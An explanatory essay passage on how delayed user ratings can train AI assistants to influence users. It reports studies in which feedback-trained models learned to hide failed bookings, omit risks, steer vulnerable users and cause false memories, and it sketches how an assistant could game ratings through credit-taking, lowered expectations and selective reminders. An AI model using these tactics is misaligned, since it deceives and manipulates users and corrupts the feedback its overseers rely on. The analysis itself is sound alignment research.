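Diana's ratings are identical to Bob's, but her case shows that an influence incentive isn't always bad. She is slumped on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she gives −100 to being nudged and +10 to being left alone. Once energised, she gives +100 to being nudged, even on days when she is tired, and −100 to being left alone.

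Most people would be more comfortable with an assistant that nudged Diana than with one that converted Bob. But no rule that uses only the rewards and how actions change them can recommend the first and forbid the second, because the two cases are mathematically identical. A thirty-day score can't distinguish such cases either. A user who moved for the money and now values the friendly office could give a 4 whether they learned something about what makes a job good or spent thirty evenings with an assistant that kept changing the subject from pay to colleagues.

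Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges by governments and employers. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards, by their own later judgment. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that an illegitimate nudge could pass this test by changing that judgment, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. A single delayed rating applies something like Paul and Sunstein's test, and Bob's case is an example of the problem Pettigrew raised. The drawback of Pettigrew's stricter test is that it would rule out nudging Diana, who objects beforehand.

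*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences represent human values well enough for AI systems to aim at them. If they don't, choosing the right moment to ask for a rating can't fully solve the problem, because the rater will still be reporting what they prefer at that moment.

### What a longer wait changes

A system's optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which its reward counts. Carroll and colleagues show that a delayed rating can lengthen this horizon even if a company trains the assistant one response at a time, using the thirty-day score as the reward for each response. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. A system of this kind acts on its current predictions, records the long-term results, retrains on them and repeats. If the predictions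 are accurate enough, the cycle converges on the policy that explicit long-term planning would have chosen.

By this argument, an assistant trained repeatedly on thirty-day scores has an effective horizon of about thirty days, even if each update concerns a single response. But accurate long-term predictions are hard to get, and users and products change over that period. It is unclear how much this weakens the effect in practice.

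Lengthening the horizon has three effects on influence, and they don't all push in the same direction.

1. More kinds of influence become possible. A system can't learn to use a form of influence that takes twenty conversations if its training covers only one. A single reply may be enough to flatter a user about a job offer, but changing what the user wants from a career will probably take longer.

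2. More of the possible influence becomes worthwhile. Changing someone's mind often costs some reward at first, as it did with Bob, and a longer horizon leaves more time to recover the cost. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two states of mind, no randomness and no way back after the change. If the average reward in the long run is higher after the influence than it could be without it, then under real-time reward every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The initial cost is paid once, so it matters less and less to the average.

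3. More of the costs of influence appear in the reward. Some influence pays off at first and does damage later, and a short horizon counts only the payoff.

Clickbait is the standard example of the third effect, and the case where waiting clearly helps. A misleading headline gets the click, so it earns more immediate reward than honest news, but it also leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while a system that plans further ahead recommends news. Under real-time reward with a fixed end date, the best policy still serves clickbait at the last step, because there are no later rewards to lower. Final reward removes that exception, because the user gives the score after becoming disillusioned.

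The assistant changes the rater in both the clickbait example and Bob's, but the change lowers the later rating of clickbait and raises that of conspiracy content. The false claims in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments were like clickbait, because customers lowered their ratings once they learned the truth. The success of hindsight training in those experiments is therefore good evidence about influence that users come to regret within the rating window, but not about influence that leaves them pleased.

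Another example from the paper combines all three effects. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence takes two steps to work and scores −10 at each. After that it earns 9 points, then 8, then 7 and so on, as its benefits wear off and turn into costs. With a one-step horizon, the influence is impossible. Under real-time reward, it is possible but not worthwhile with a horizon of two to five steps, optimal from six to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16 onward. A company using this objective that extended its horizon from five steps to ten to get better information could create an incentive for influence that wasn't there before.

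Final reward makes the problematic range wider. With the same numbers, its formula makes influence optimal for horizons from two steps, the shortest at which influence is possible, to 20, and influence ties with leaving the person alone at 21. The early loss no longer discourages influence, because the person looking back doesn't count the first two steps as losses. A long enough horizon still removes the incentive in this example, but only because the benefits of the influence eventually turn into losses that the changed person recognises. Bob never regrets his conversion, so no horizon is long enough in his case.

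Real systems also have many kinds of influence available at once, each with its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops serving clickbait when its horizon gets longer, but then learns to addict its users. YouTube actually tried longer horizons, partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. Whether deployed recommenders had learned harmful long-term influence was still an open question when they wrote.

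## Steering users toward choices that confirm themselves

People who act on advice usually find out how their choice turned out, but not how the alternative would have. Their later ratings therefore depend mostly on whether the choice went well, and hardly at all on whether another would have gone better. An assistant can raise these ratings by steering users toward options that rarely disappoint. It doesn't have to say anything false, and the users' ratings can be sincere.

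### A safe option can outscore a better one

Suppose the user now has two job offers. Offer A is an ambitious role that is worth a lot if it works out, and offer B is a routine one that is worth less but seldom goes wrong.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user if it works out | 10 | 5 |
| Worth to the user if it doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that it works out | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Average worth | 7 | 4.75 |
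| Users who approve, if any success earns approval | 70% | 95% |

On average, A is worth almost 50% more than B. But if users approve of the advice whenever the job works out, recommending B gets far more approval, so training would teach the policy to recommend B.

A finer scale helps only if users have some idea of what they missed. Suppose that a failed job earns the advice a 1 and a successful A earns it a 5, so that recommending A averages 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. A successful B is worth half as much as a successful A, which would put it at 3. Recommending B then averages 2.9, and A wins. But if users who are content in job B give a 4, B averages 3.85 and wins narrowly. In general, write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the ratings after a success, $r_0$ for the rating after a failure, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the chances of success. B has the higher average whenever

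$$\frac{r_B - r_0}{r_A - r_0} > \frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{0.7}{0.95} \approx 0.74$$

So B wins if its success seems more than 74% as good as A's, although it is worth only 50% as much. A user who has never worked in job A has little reason to rate B lower.

A rater who could see both outcomes would reach a different verdict. If the two jobs succeed or fail independently, A turns out better in 70% of cases, B turns out better in 28.5%, and both fail in the remaining 1.5%. An ordinary user sees only how the chosen job turned out, and waiting longer doesn't reveal how the other would have gone.

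In theory, the hindsight value that Liang and colleagues define avoids this problem, because it is 7 for A and 4.75 for B. But a company collects ratings, and those match the hindsight value only if users score a modest success in proportion to what it was worth. In their shop example, the customer who overpaid for a dishwasher had a satisfactory outcome and couldn't see a better one.

Much advice involves no such conflict, which arises only when the better option is also much more likely to disappoint. If B's chance of success were 0.75 instead of 0.95, B would win only if a successful B seemed at least 93% as good as a successful A. Advice about starting a business or moving abroad probably meets these conditions more often than advice about dishwashers.

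### Advice against acting

Users who do nothing may have no outcome to judge. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, people who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating, so their hindsight rating was effectively a second immediate rating. The study measured regret only among buyers, so the regret rate couldn't include people who had missed a good purchase.

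Advice against acting can escape correction, though this is an inference from the study's design and not one of its findings. In the single job offer, a good move is still worth +1, a bad one −1 and staying 0. Suppose that users who accept rate the advice 5 if the job works out and 1 if it doesn't, while users who decline rate it 4 because they saw nothing go wrong. If the job has a chance $p$ of working out, advice to accept averages $1 + 4p$, which is above 4 only if $p$ is above 0.75. But accepting is the better decision whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, advice to decline is worse for the user but gets the higher average rating.

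The size of this bias depends on how highly people rate advice they can't check. If users who declined gave a 3 instead of a 4, the two thresholds would be the same and the bias would disappear. The size also depends on whether users can later learn how the rejected option turned out. Someone who decided against buying shares can look up the price a month later, and someone who turned down a job may hear from the person who took it, but someone who decided against moving abroad will probably never learn how the move would have gone.

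The shopping experiments don't suggest that hindsight training made the assistant too cautious. Its human customers did better on average than if they had bought nothing, which an assistant that only discouraged purchases could not have achieved. But these experiments were an easy case, because each customer had one fixed requirement and the products could be checked. Evidence of a model learning to talk users out of things comes from a different experiment.

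### Training on users who report back

The closest test of this route is in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Language models played all the users.

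In each round, the assistant held many conversations, and a simulated user scored its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team then updated the assistant using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that can learn from individual labels without paired comparisons. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The four settings included about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

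| Setting | What the user brings | What raises the rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A problem such as gambling, smoking or anger | Encouraging the behaviour, for users who want that | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A request to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Not mentioning that the booking failed | To claim success, ignore the error or cast doubt on the plan |
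| Action-advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Action-advice is the important setting here, because the user makes a choice in the world and the result affects later feedback. It covers eight kinds of temptation, including gambling, overspending, extreme sports and neglecting medication. Each conversation runs as follows:

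1. The user describes a choice. In one example, a stressed office worker asks whether online bingo is a safe way to unwind or might lead to worse gambling.
2. The assistant replies.
3. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation draws the user's decision at random using that estimate.
4. The simulated user reports the decision and how it felt. By design, users who went ahead had a good experience.
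5. The assistant replies again.

The instructions describe the simulated user, who rates each reply, as emotional and likely to rate according to mood. They also restrict each score to the latest reply, so the second rating is not a hindsight rating of the original advice. The advice affects it indirectly, by leading to a choice that puts the user in a good mood. This effect would influence a thirty-day score more directly, because the company would ask about the advice itself.

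The assistant learned to leave out the negative consequences of the risky choice, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The original model had occasionally behaved badly in this setting but almost never otherwise. Across the settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the algorithm only tries random variations on what the model already tends to write. Some of the behaviour also spread to situations outside training, as when the model trained on action-advice consistently lied about failed bookings, which it had never encountered in training.

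Williams and colleagues call the action-advice set-up unrealistic because it makes harmful choices lead to better feedback. The experiment therefore can't show how often risky advice would earn better feedback from actual users, which is a serious limitation, since some of them would lose money at bingo and blame the chatbot. It does show that when harmful choices lead to better feedback, fairly crude training is enough to make a model encourage them despite its safety training. The team says it aimed to establish that these behaviours can emerge, not how common they would be.

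### Talking users out of a booking

In booking-assistance, the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see, and users give lower ratings if the assistant mentions it. Instead of mentioning the error, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book, or question whether they should book at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they really want to visit New York in this weather.

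The team then tried to filter out the bad behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini remove any conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The filter could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The assistant no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking. One simulated user wanted to fly from San Francisco to Bali and mentioned being worried about mischievous monkeys at the temples. After filtered training, the model wrote a plan to encourage other dates or destinations that might involve fewer monkeys.

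A delayed rating would probably have much the same effect as this filter. A traveller given a false confirmation finds out at the airport at the latest, and will give a terrible score at thirty days. Williams and colleagues remark that users would probably discover the lies eventually. But a traveller who stays at home because of the monkeys never learns that the booking had failed, and may even be grateful for the warning. Delay would therefore discourage the lie but not the nudge. This is the best available illustration of how advice against acting can escape correction, but it is only an illustration, because nobody in the experiment collected a rating after the date of the trip.

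Filtering gave mixed results elsewhere too. The team tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. They often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through. In action-advice, the filter often failed to detect the nudging. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

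### Picking out the users who will approve

Even if most users resented being steered and gave low ratings, a policy could learn to give self-confirming advice by steering only the users who will be pleased. Williams and colleagues tested this in therapy-talk by dividing users into two groups. One group wanted the assistant to support their bad habit, and the assistant's background notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other group wanted help to stop, and the notes described them as independent. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit for them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

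The model also learned to target vulnerable users when the notes didn't contain the word "gullible". It learned even faster when the only difference was that one group liked red and the other liked blue. When the opening messages and notes were identical, it had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. These tests used an even mix of the two groups, so they don't show that such faint cues would be enough when only 2% of users are vulnerable.

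Williams and colleagues argue that a model could similarly identify the users most likely to enjoy a risky choice and encourage only them. This partly answers the objection that action-advice is unrealistic, because the choice no longer has to please everyone. Good advice should also do this up to a point, since someone who would thrive in a risky job should hear more encouragement than someone who would hate it. Such targeting becomes a problem when the users who will be pleased on the rating date are not the ones who will be better off.

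A company might not notice the difference, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues made trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and 19 of 20 responses still recommended it. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

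### From two messages to thirty days

Conversations in the main experiments had at most two rated replies. In exploratory runs the team extended training to up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond the level seen with one or two. The team attributes this to its training method and expects better methods to make manipulation more effective. But the experiment provides no evidence that a policy can learn to steer a choice whose reward arrives after a month of other conversations.

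The models were also small by current standards. The team found the same increase in problematic behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't peculiar to one model. The experiments involved no real users, partly because training an assistant on people's actual drug use or gambling would have been unethical. The team points instead to concurrent work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, whose study with human evaluators found that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right.

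Later work has added more evidence about manipulation than about self-confirming choices. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) groups the result with findings from 2025 and 2026 that misaligned training examples and conversations with biased users can also produce manipulation or broader dishonesty. It also lists newer countermeasures, such as training rewards aimed at deception. But these would not obviously stop an assistant from recommending offer B, since that recommendation involves no deception. No one appears to have repeated the action-advice experiment with real people or with a delay of days.

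### Do people act on what a chatbot advises?

Steering only matters if users follow the advice. Williams and colleagues had a language model make that decision, but there is now good evidence about people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

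In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People followed career advice somewhat less often (64.8%) than health advice (73.0%). The rate did not vary detectably with the stakes, and it stayed above 60% for the advice that an automated grader scored as hardest to reverse and most consequential. However, few conversations were about anything very serious, and all these figures are self-reported.

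Participants in the trial also answered a question close to a delayed rating: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was nearly the same for advice about personal problems (1.00) and hobbies (0.98). But after two to three weeks, the advice groups' well-being was no better than the control group's. If following advice causes the higher score, a company that trained on such answers would reward its assistant for getting people to act, even if acting did them no more good than chatting about a hobby.

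It is far from certain that following the advice raised people's scores, because they chose for themselves whether to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that those who did may have been readier to change their lives anyway, or may have said what they thought the researchers expected to hear. The wording of the question probably also widened the gap between followers and non-followers, since someone who followed no advice can hardly say that it helped. The average score was no higher in the advice groups, although more people in them followed the advice. But if following the advice raised a person's score by one point, the 16-percentage-point difference in following would raise the average by only about 0.16 points, which the study may have been unable to detect.

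An assistant may be able to influence how often people follow its advice. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and because the researchers assigned this at random, the increase can be attributed to personalisation. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, though an overall measure of sycophancy showed no such relationship. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people facing a moral dilemma followed advice just as readily when it came without an argument. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of the dilemma. If so, an assistant may be able to steer a user towards offer B just by recommending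 it, without giving reasons.

### Do people come to favour what they chose?

Post-choice justification, the tendency to like something more because one has chosen it, would make self-confirming advice even more effective. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s with the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of items, such as music albums or jobs, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The traditional explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that rejecting something attractive is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

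In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the method would produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain the flaw in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Ratings are slightly random, so a person who gives two jobs a 7 seldom likes them exactly equally. Suppose the person's real opinions are 6.6 and 7.4. The person will probably choose the second job, and will on average rate the jobs closer to 6.6 and 7.4 the next time. The choice only revealed this gap, but it seems to have caused it. Izuma and Murayama simulated such an experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences and reproduced the classic result.

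To correct for this, researchers can have a second group rate the items twice before choosing. The choice can't have caused any change between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one in the ordinary experiment. They can also make the choice meaningless. In a study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. They still came to prefer the destinations they thought they had picked, but not those a computer picked for them.

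Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies, most of which had the flaw, found an effect of 0.61. Post-choice justification therefore seems to be real but less than half as large as psychologists had thought. Even the evidence for that is weak, because the four studies were small and several of the individual results were only marginally significant.

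Chen and Risen's argument also applies to chatbot ratings. Users who follow a piece of advice probably liked it better from the start, so higher thirty-day scores among them would not show that acting on the advice made them like it more. The same problem affects how to interpret the one-point gap in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues.

It is also unclear whether the effect lasts for thirty days. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on preferences for smells, describes two early experiments that followed people for longer than usual. In one, the shift in people's ratings of books persisted after 30 minutes. In the other, which was about jobs, people regretted their choice after four minutes, favoured it after 15 and showed no change after 90. Both experiments predate the critique. Sharot's group later retested people after three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that the study reported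 no significant difference from the control condition by then.

Even a lasting effect would not necessarily change what a policy learns. If people warm equally to whatever they chose, the scores for A and B rise together and training favours the same advice as before. One possible exception comes from the holiday experiment, where people warmed only to destinations they believed they had chosen themselves. An assistant might therefore score slightly better by leaving users believing the decision was their own. The other exception is that a user who has grown fond of job B may rate it closer to a successful A than it deserves. In the example of the two offers, a successful B that deserves a 3 has to be rated about 3.95 before the assistant gains by recommending it. Ratings in the human shopping study had standard deviations of about 1 to 1.5 points, so an effect of 0.26 would add perhaps 0.2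 to 0.4 points. That is well short of the roughly 0.95 needed, which suggests that B's advantage would come mainly from users never having seen job A.

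## Managing what users later believe and remember

Two users can have the same month in the same job and give different scores on the thirty-day question. Each score depends partly on what the user expected, whom they credit or blame, what they never found out, and how they remember the weeks in between. An assistant that talks to the user before and after the decision can influence all of these without giving better advice.

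### Lowering expectations beforehand

Suppose the assistant recommends the job but warns that the first few months will probably be miserable. If they are merely dull, the user may be pleasantly surprised and rate the advice highly. This is what contrast theory predicts, since it holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Assimilation theory predicts the opposite, that people see roughly what they expected and so high expectations lead to high ratings.

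*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compared the two theories in an experiment with 260 people, who each planned a holiday with what appeared to be an AI agent. A hidden person wrote the replies, so the agent always performed at a human level. Beforehand, participants saw a metaphor for the agent, such as a toddler or a shrewd executive, and the hidden operators didn't know which one. Metaphors that suggested low competence led to better ratings afterwards, as contrast theory predicts. So did metaphors that suggested warmth, which fits assimilation theory. But when asked which agents they would like to try, people preferred the ones that sounded competent. Modesty may therefore make an assistant less appealing at first but lead to better ratings later. The participants rated the agent right after using it, though, rather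 than rating the results of its advice a month later.

A small calculation shows what contrast would do to a hindsight rating. Write $u$ for what the outcome was worth to the user and $e$ for what the user had expected it to be worth, and suppose that

$$\text{rating} = u + c\,(u - e)$$

where $c$ is the strength of the contrast effect. In the job-offer example, a good move is worth +1, a bad one −1 and staying 0, and the job has a 0.6 chance of working out. The table uses $c = 0.5$, which is only an illustration.

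| Chance the user believes in | What the user does | Expected worth | Average real worth | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Accepts | 0.80 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | Accepts | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.51 | Accepts | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the contrast effect, the first three rows would get the same hindsight rating. With it, the highest-rated answer is the most pessimistic one that still leads the user to accept. Moving from immediate to hindsight ratings could therefore replace a bias towards exaggeration with a bias towards understatement. If assimilation were stronger than contrast, $c$ would be negative and the ratings would again favour exaggeration.

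Understating how good a new job will be would lead some users to turn down a job they should have taken. Users differ in how much they give up by leaving their old job, and an assistant can't know exactly how pessimistic it can be before a particular user declines. The table doesn't show this harm because the user in it accepts the job anyway.

### Taking credit and avoiding blame

An assistant can also influence how much users credit or blame its advice for a result. If a user's new job goes well, the assistant might remind them of the interview questions they prepared together. If the job goes badly, the assistant might say that nobody could have foreseen the reorganisation, or that the user should have asked about the hours before signing the contract.

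An assistant could raise its ratings a lot by getting users to credit it for successes and not blame it for failures. Suppose users start from a score of 3, then add up to two points for a success or subtract up to two for a failure, in proportion to how much of the result they attribute to the advice. If they attribute half of every result to the advice, and the job works out 60% of the time, the average score is 3.2. If they attribute 90% of a success but only 10% of a failure to it, the average is 4.0. Keeping the even split and raising the chance of success to 90% would give only 3.8, so in this example skewing the credit improves the score more than making the advice much better.

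An assistant can honestly explain that good advice sometimes turns out badly because of luck, and doing so could make the ratings more accurate. It games the ratings when it attributes failures to luck and successes to its own advice.

Users' memories may not correct the skew. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, the researchers asked them who had produced each idea and piece of text. People who had used the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, especially when it had produced only the idea or only the text. Participants also tended to be overconfident. A decision to take a job usually involves a similar mix, with some reasons coming from the user and some from the assistant. But no chatbot in the experiment tried to claim credit, so the results show only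 that people's memory of who contributed what is a weak safeguard.

### Failures the user can't check

Some failures never affect the rating because the user doesn't know about them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what ordinary RLHF teaches a policy when raters see only part of what happened.

Let $s$ be the full course of events and $o(s)$ the part of it that the rater sees. From that part, the rater forms beliefs $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about what really happened. If $G(s)$ is the true worth of the events, their worth as the rater estimates it is

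$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, called $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true average $J$. The rater can make two kinds of error. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$, to define two failures, each relative to a policy that is truly best for the user:

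- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy makes raters overestimate it more, and that it scores higher on $J_{\text{obs}}$ as a result.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy makes raters underestimate it less, but does so at a real cost to the user, so that $J$ falls.

They prove that if the policy RLHF prefers is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not one that RLHF prefers, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The main reason follows from the definitions, which imply that

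$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

If a policy serves users worse than the best policy but gets better ratings, its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. Raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

In the first example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the policy learns to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who is too suspicious may assume that the assistant skipped the step, so the policy learns to produce a long log that proves the installation succeeded, even though the rater would rather not read it.

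Both failures could occur with the job offer. If the user asks the assistant to check the new employer's finances and it finds nothing usable but doesn't say so, the user may assume that it checked and found no problems. This is deceptive inflation. If the assistant reads the contract and finds nothing wrong, it might send ten pages on every harmless clause to prove that it did the work. This would be overjustification, because the user would spend an evening reading a report that could have been one sentence.

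If the rater eventually saw everything, $G_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $G$, both errors would be zero, and both failures would disappear. A delayed rating achieves this only for events that the user discovers within the rating window. The user would discover a false booking confirmation at the airport and a false claim about the salary on the first payday. But an employer with weak finances may keep paying its staff for a year, so the assistant's silence about the failed search would still help its score after thirty days.

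Overjustification is less useful when success is visible, because the user can already see, for example, that the pay is good. It remains useful when success means that something didn't happen. If the assistant persuaded the user to have a harsh clause removed from the contract, the user won't notice any effect in the first month and may never notice one. The assistant would score better by bringing it up repeatedly. In another example, Lang and colleagues show that the same incentives apply to events outside the policy's control, so the policy tries to hide bad luck and gives something up to reveal good luck.

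Modelling what raters can see and what they believe can help. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed. The policy became optimal in three of them, though they attribute one success to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best policy, even with a correct model of the rater's beliefs. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which is much harder with real users than in a simulation.

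The theory leaves out two things that matter for a thirty-day rating. It assumes that what raters see depends only on the world, not on what the assistant tells them, and that raters' state of mind doesn't change over time. Lang and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation with the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely says they are growing. An assistant that discusses the new job with the user every evening is in a similar position because it helps shape the user's account of the month.

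### Retelling the month

Suppose the user had a bad second week at the new job and mentions it again in the fourth. The assistant could reply that everyone has a rough second week and that the user's manager had been very supportive. The remark about the manager could raise the score whether it is an invented memory or a true but selective reminder of something the user said earlier.

There is direct evidence that chatbots can cause false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. They divided the participants into four groups. The control group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of them misleading. One misleading question mentioned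 the car the robbers arrived in, although they had come on foot.

One of these groups answered a written survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third answered a chatbot that used a language model to reply. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted that there was a car, the chatbot confirmed the detail, elaborated on it and praised the person's attention. Everyone took the memory test on the same day and again a week later.

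| Group | False memories on the day (out of 5) | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot using a language model | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the first day, the language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control group had. A week later, the gap had narrowed from 1.28 to 0.82, but only because the control group's memories had become less accurate. The people the chatbot had misled had not recovered, and they were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own.

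People care more about a month in a new job than about a stranger's robbery, live through it for longer, and can check many of its details with colleagues. The false memories in the experiment were also about details that participants had little reason to notice. It would probably be harder to mislead users about whether they enjoyed their second week than about what their manager said in it. Chan and colleagues wrote the misleading questions themselves, so the chatbot only had to reinforce them.

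Recasting can also influence what users believe about the alternatives. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a language model instructed to argue for or against it. A user might be similarly unsure whether the old employer was really going to cut jobs. After measuring the change in belief, the researchers gave anyone the model had deceived a second conversation that corrected its false claims. An assistant that benefited from a user's mistaken belief would have no incentive to correct it before the rating.

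### Remembering the worst moment and the last one

Selective reminders may work because, according to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end rather than by adding up each moment.

In the original demonstration, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most of them. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

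Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure slightly longer but its last minutes milder. Patients reported their pain every minute and rated the total discomfort once the sedatives had worn off.

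| Measure (0 to 10, higher is worse) | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at the worst moment | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the final minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, rated afterwards | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The milder ending improved patients' ratings by half a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. It had less effect on what they did later. Over about five years, 53% of patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' histories and findings.

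In the job-offer example, an assistant might suggest that the user celebrate the first month with colleagues, just before the survey, or it might end the last conversation before the survey on something that had gone well. Carroll and colleagues' model implies that the best time to influence a rater is just before the rating, and the peak-end rule suggests one way this could happen.

However, the rule is weaker than its name suggests. Even in the colonoscopy trial, patients' ratings correlated more closely with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their pain at the end (0.33). *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* describes a similar trial in which some people finished an exercise test with two easier minutes. Among them, the worst breathlessness predicted what they later recalled, and including their breathlessness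 at the end did not improve the prediction.

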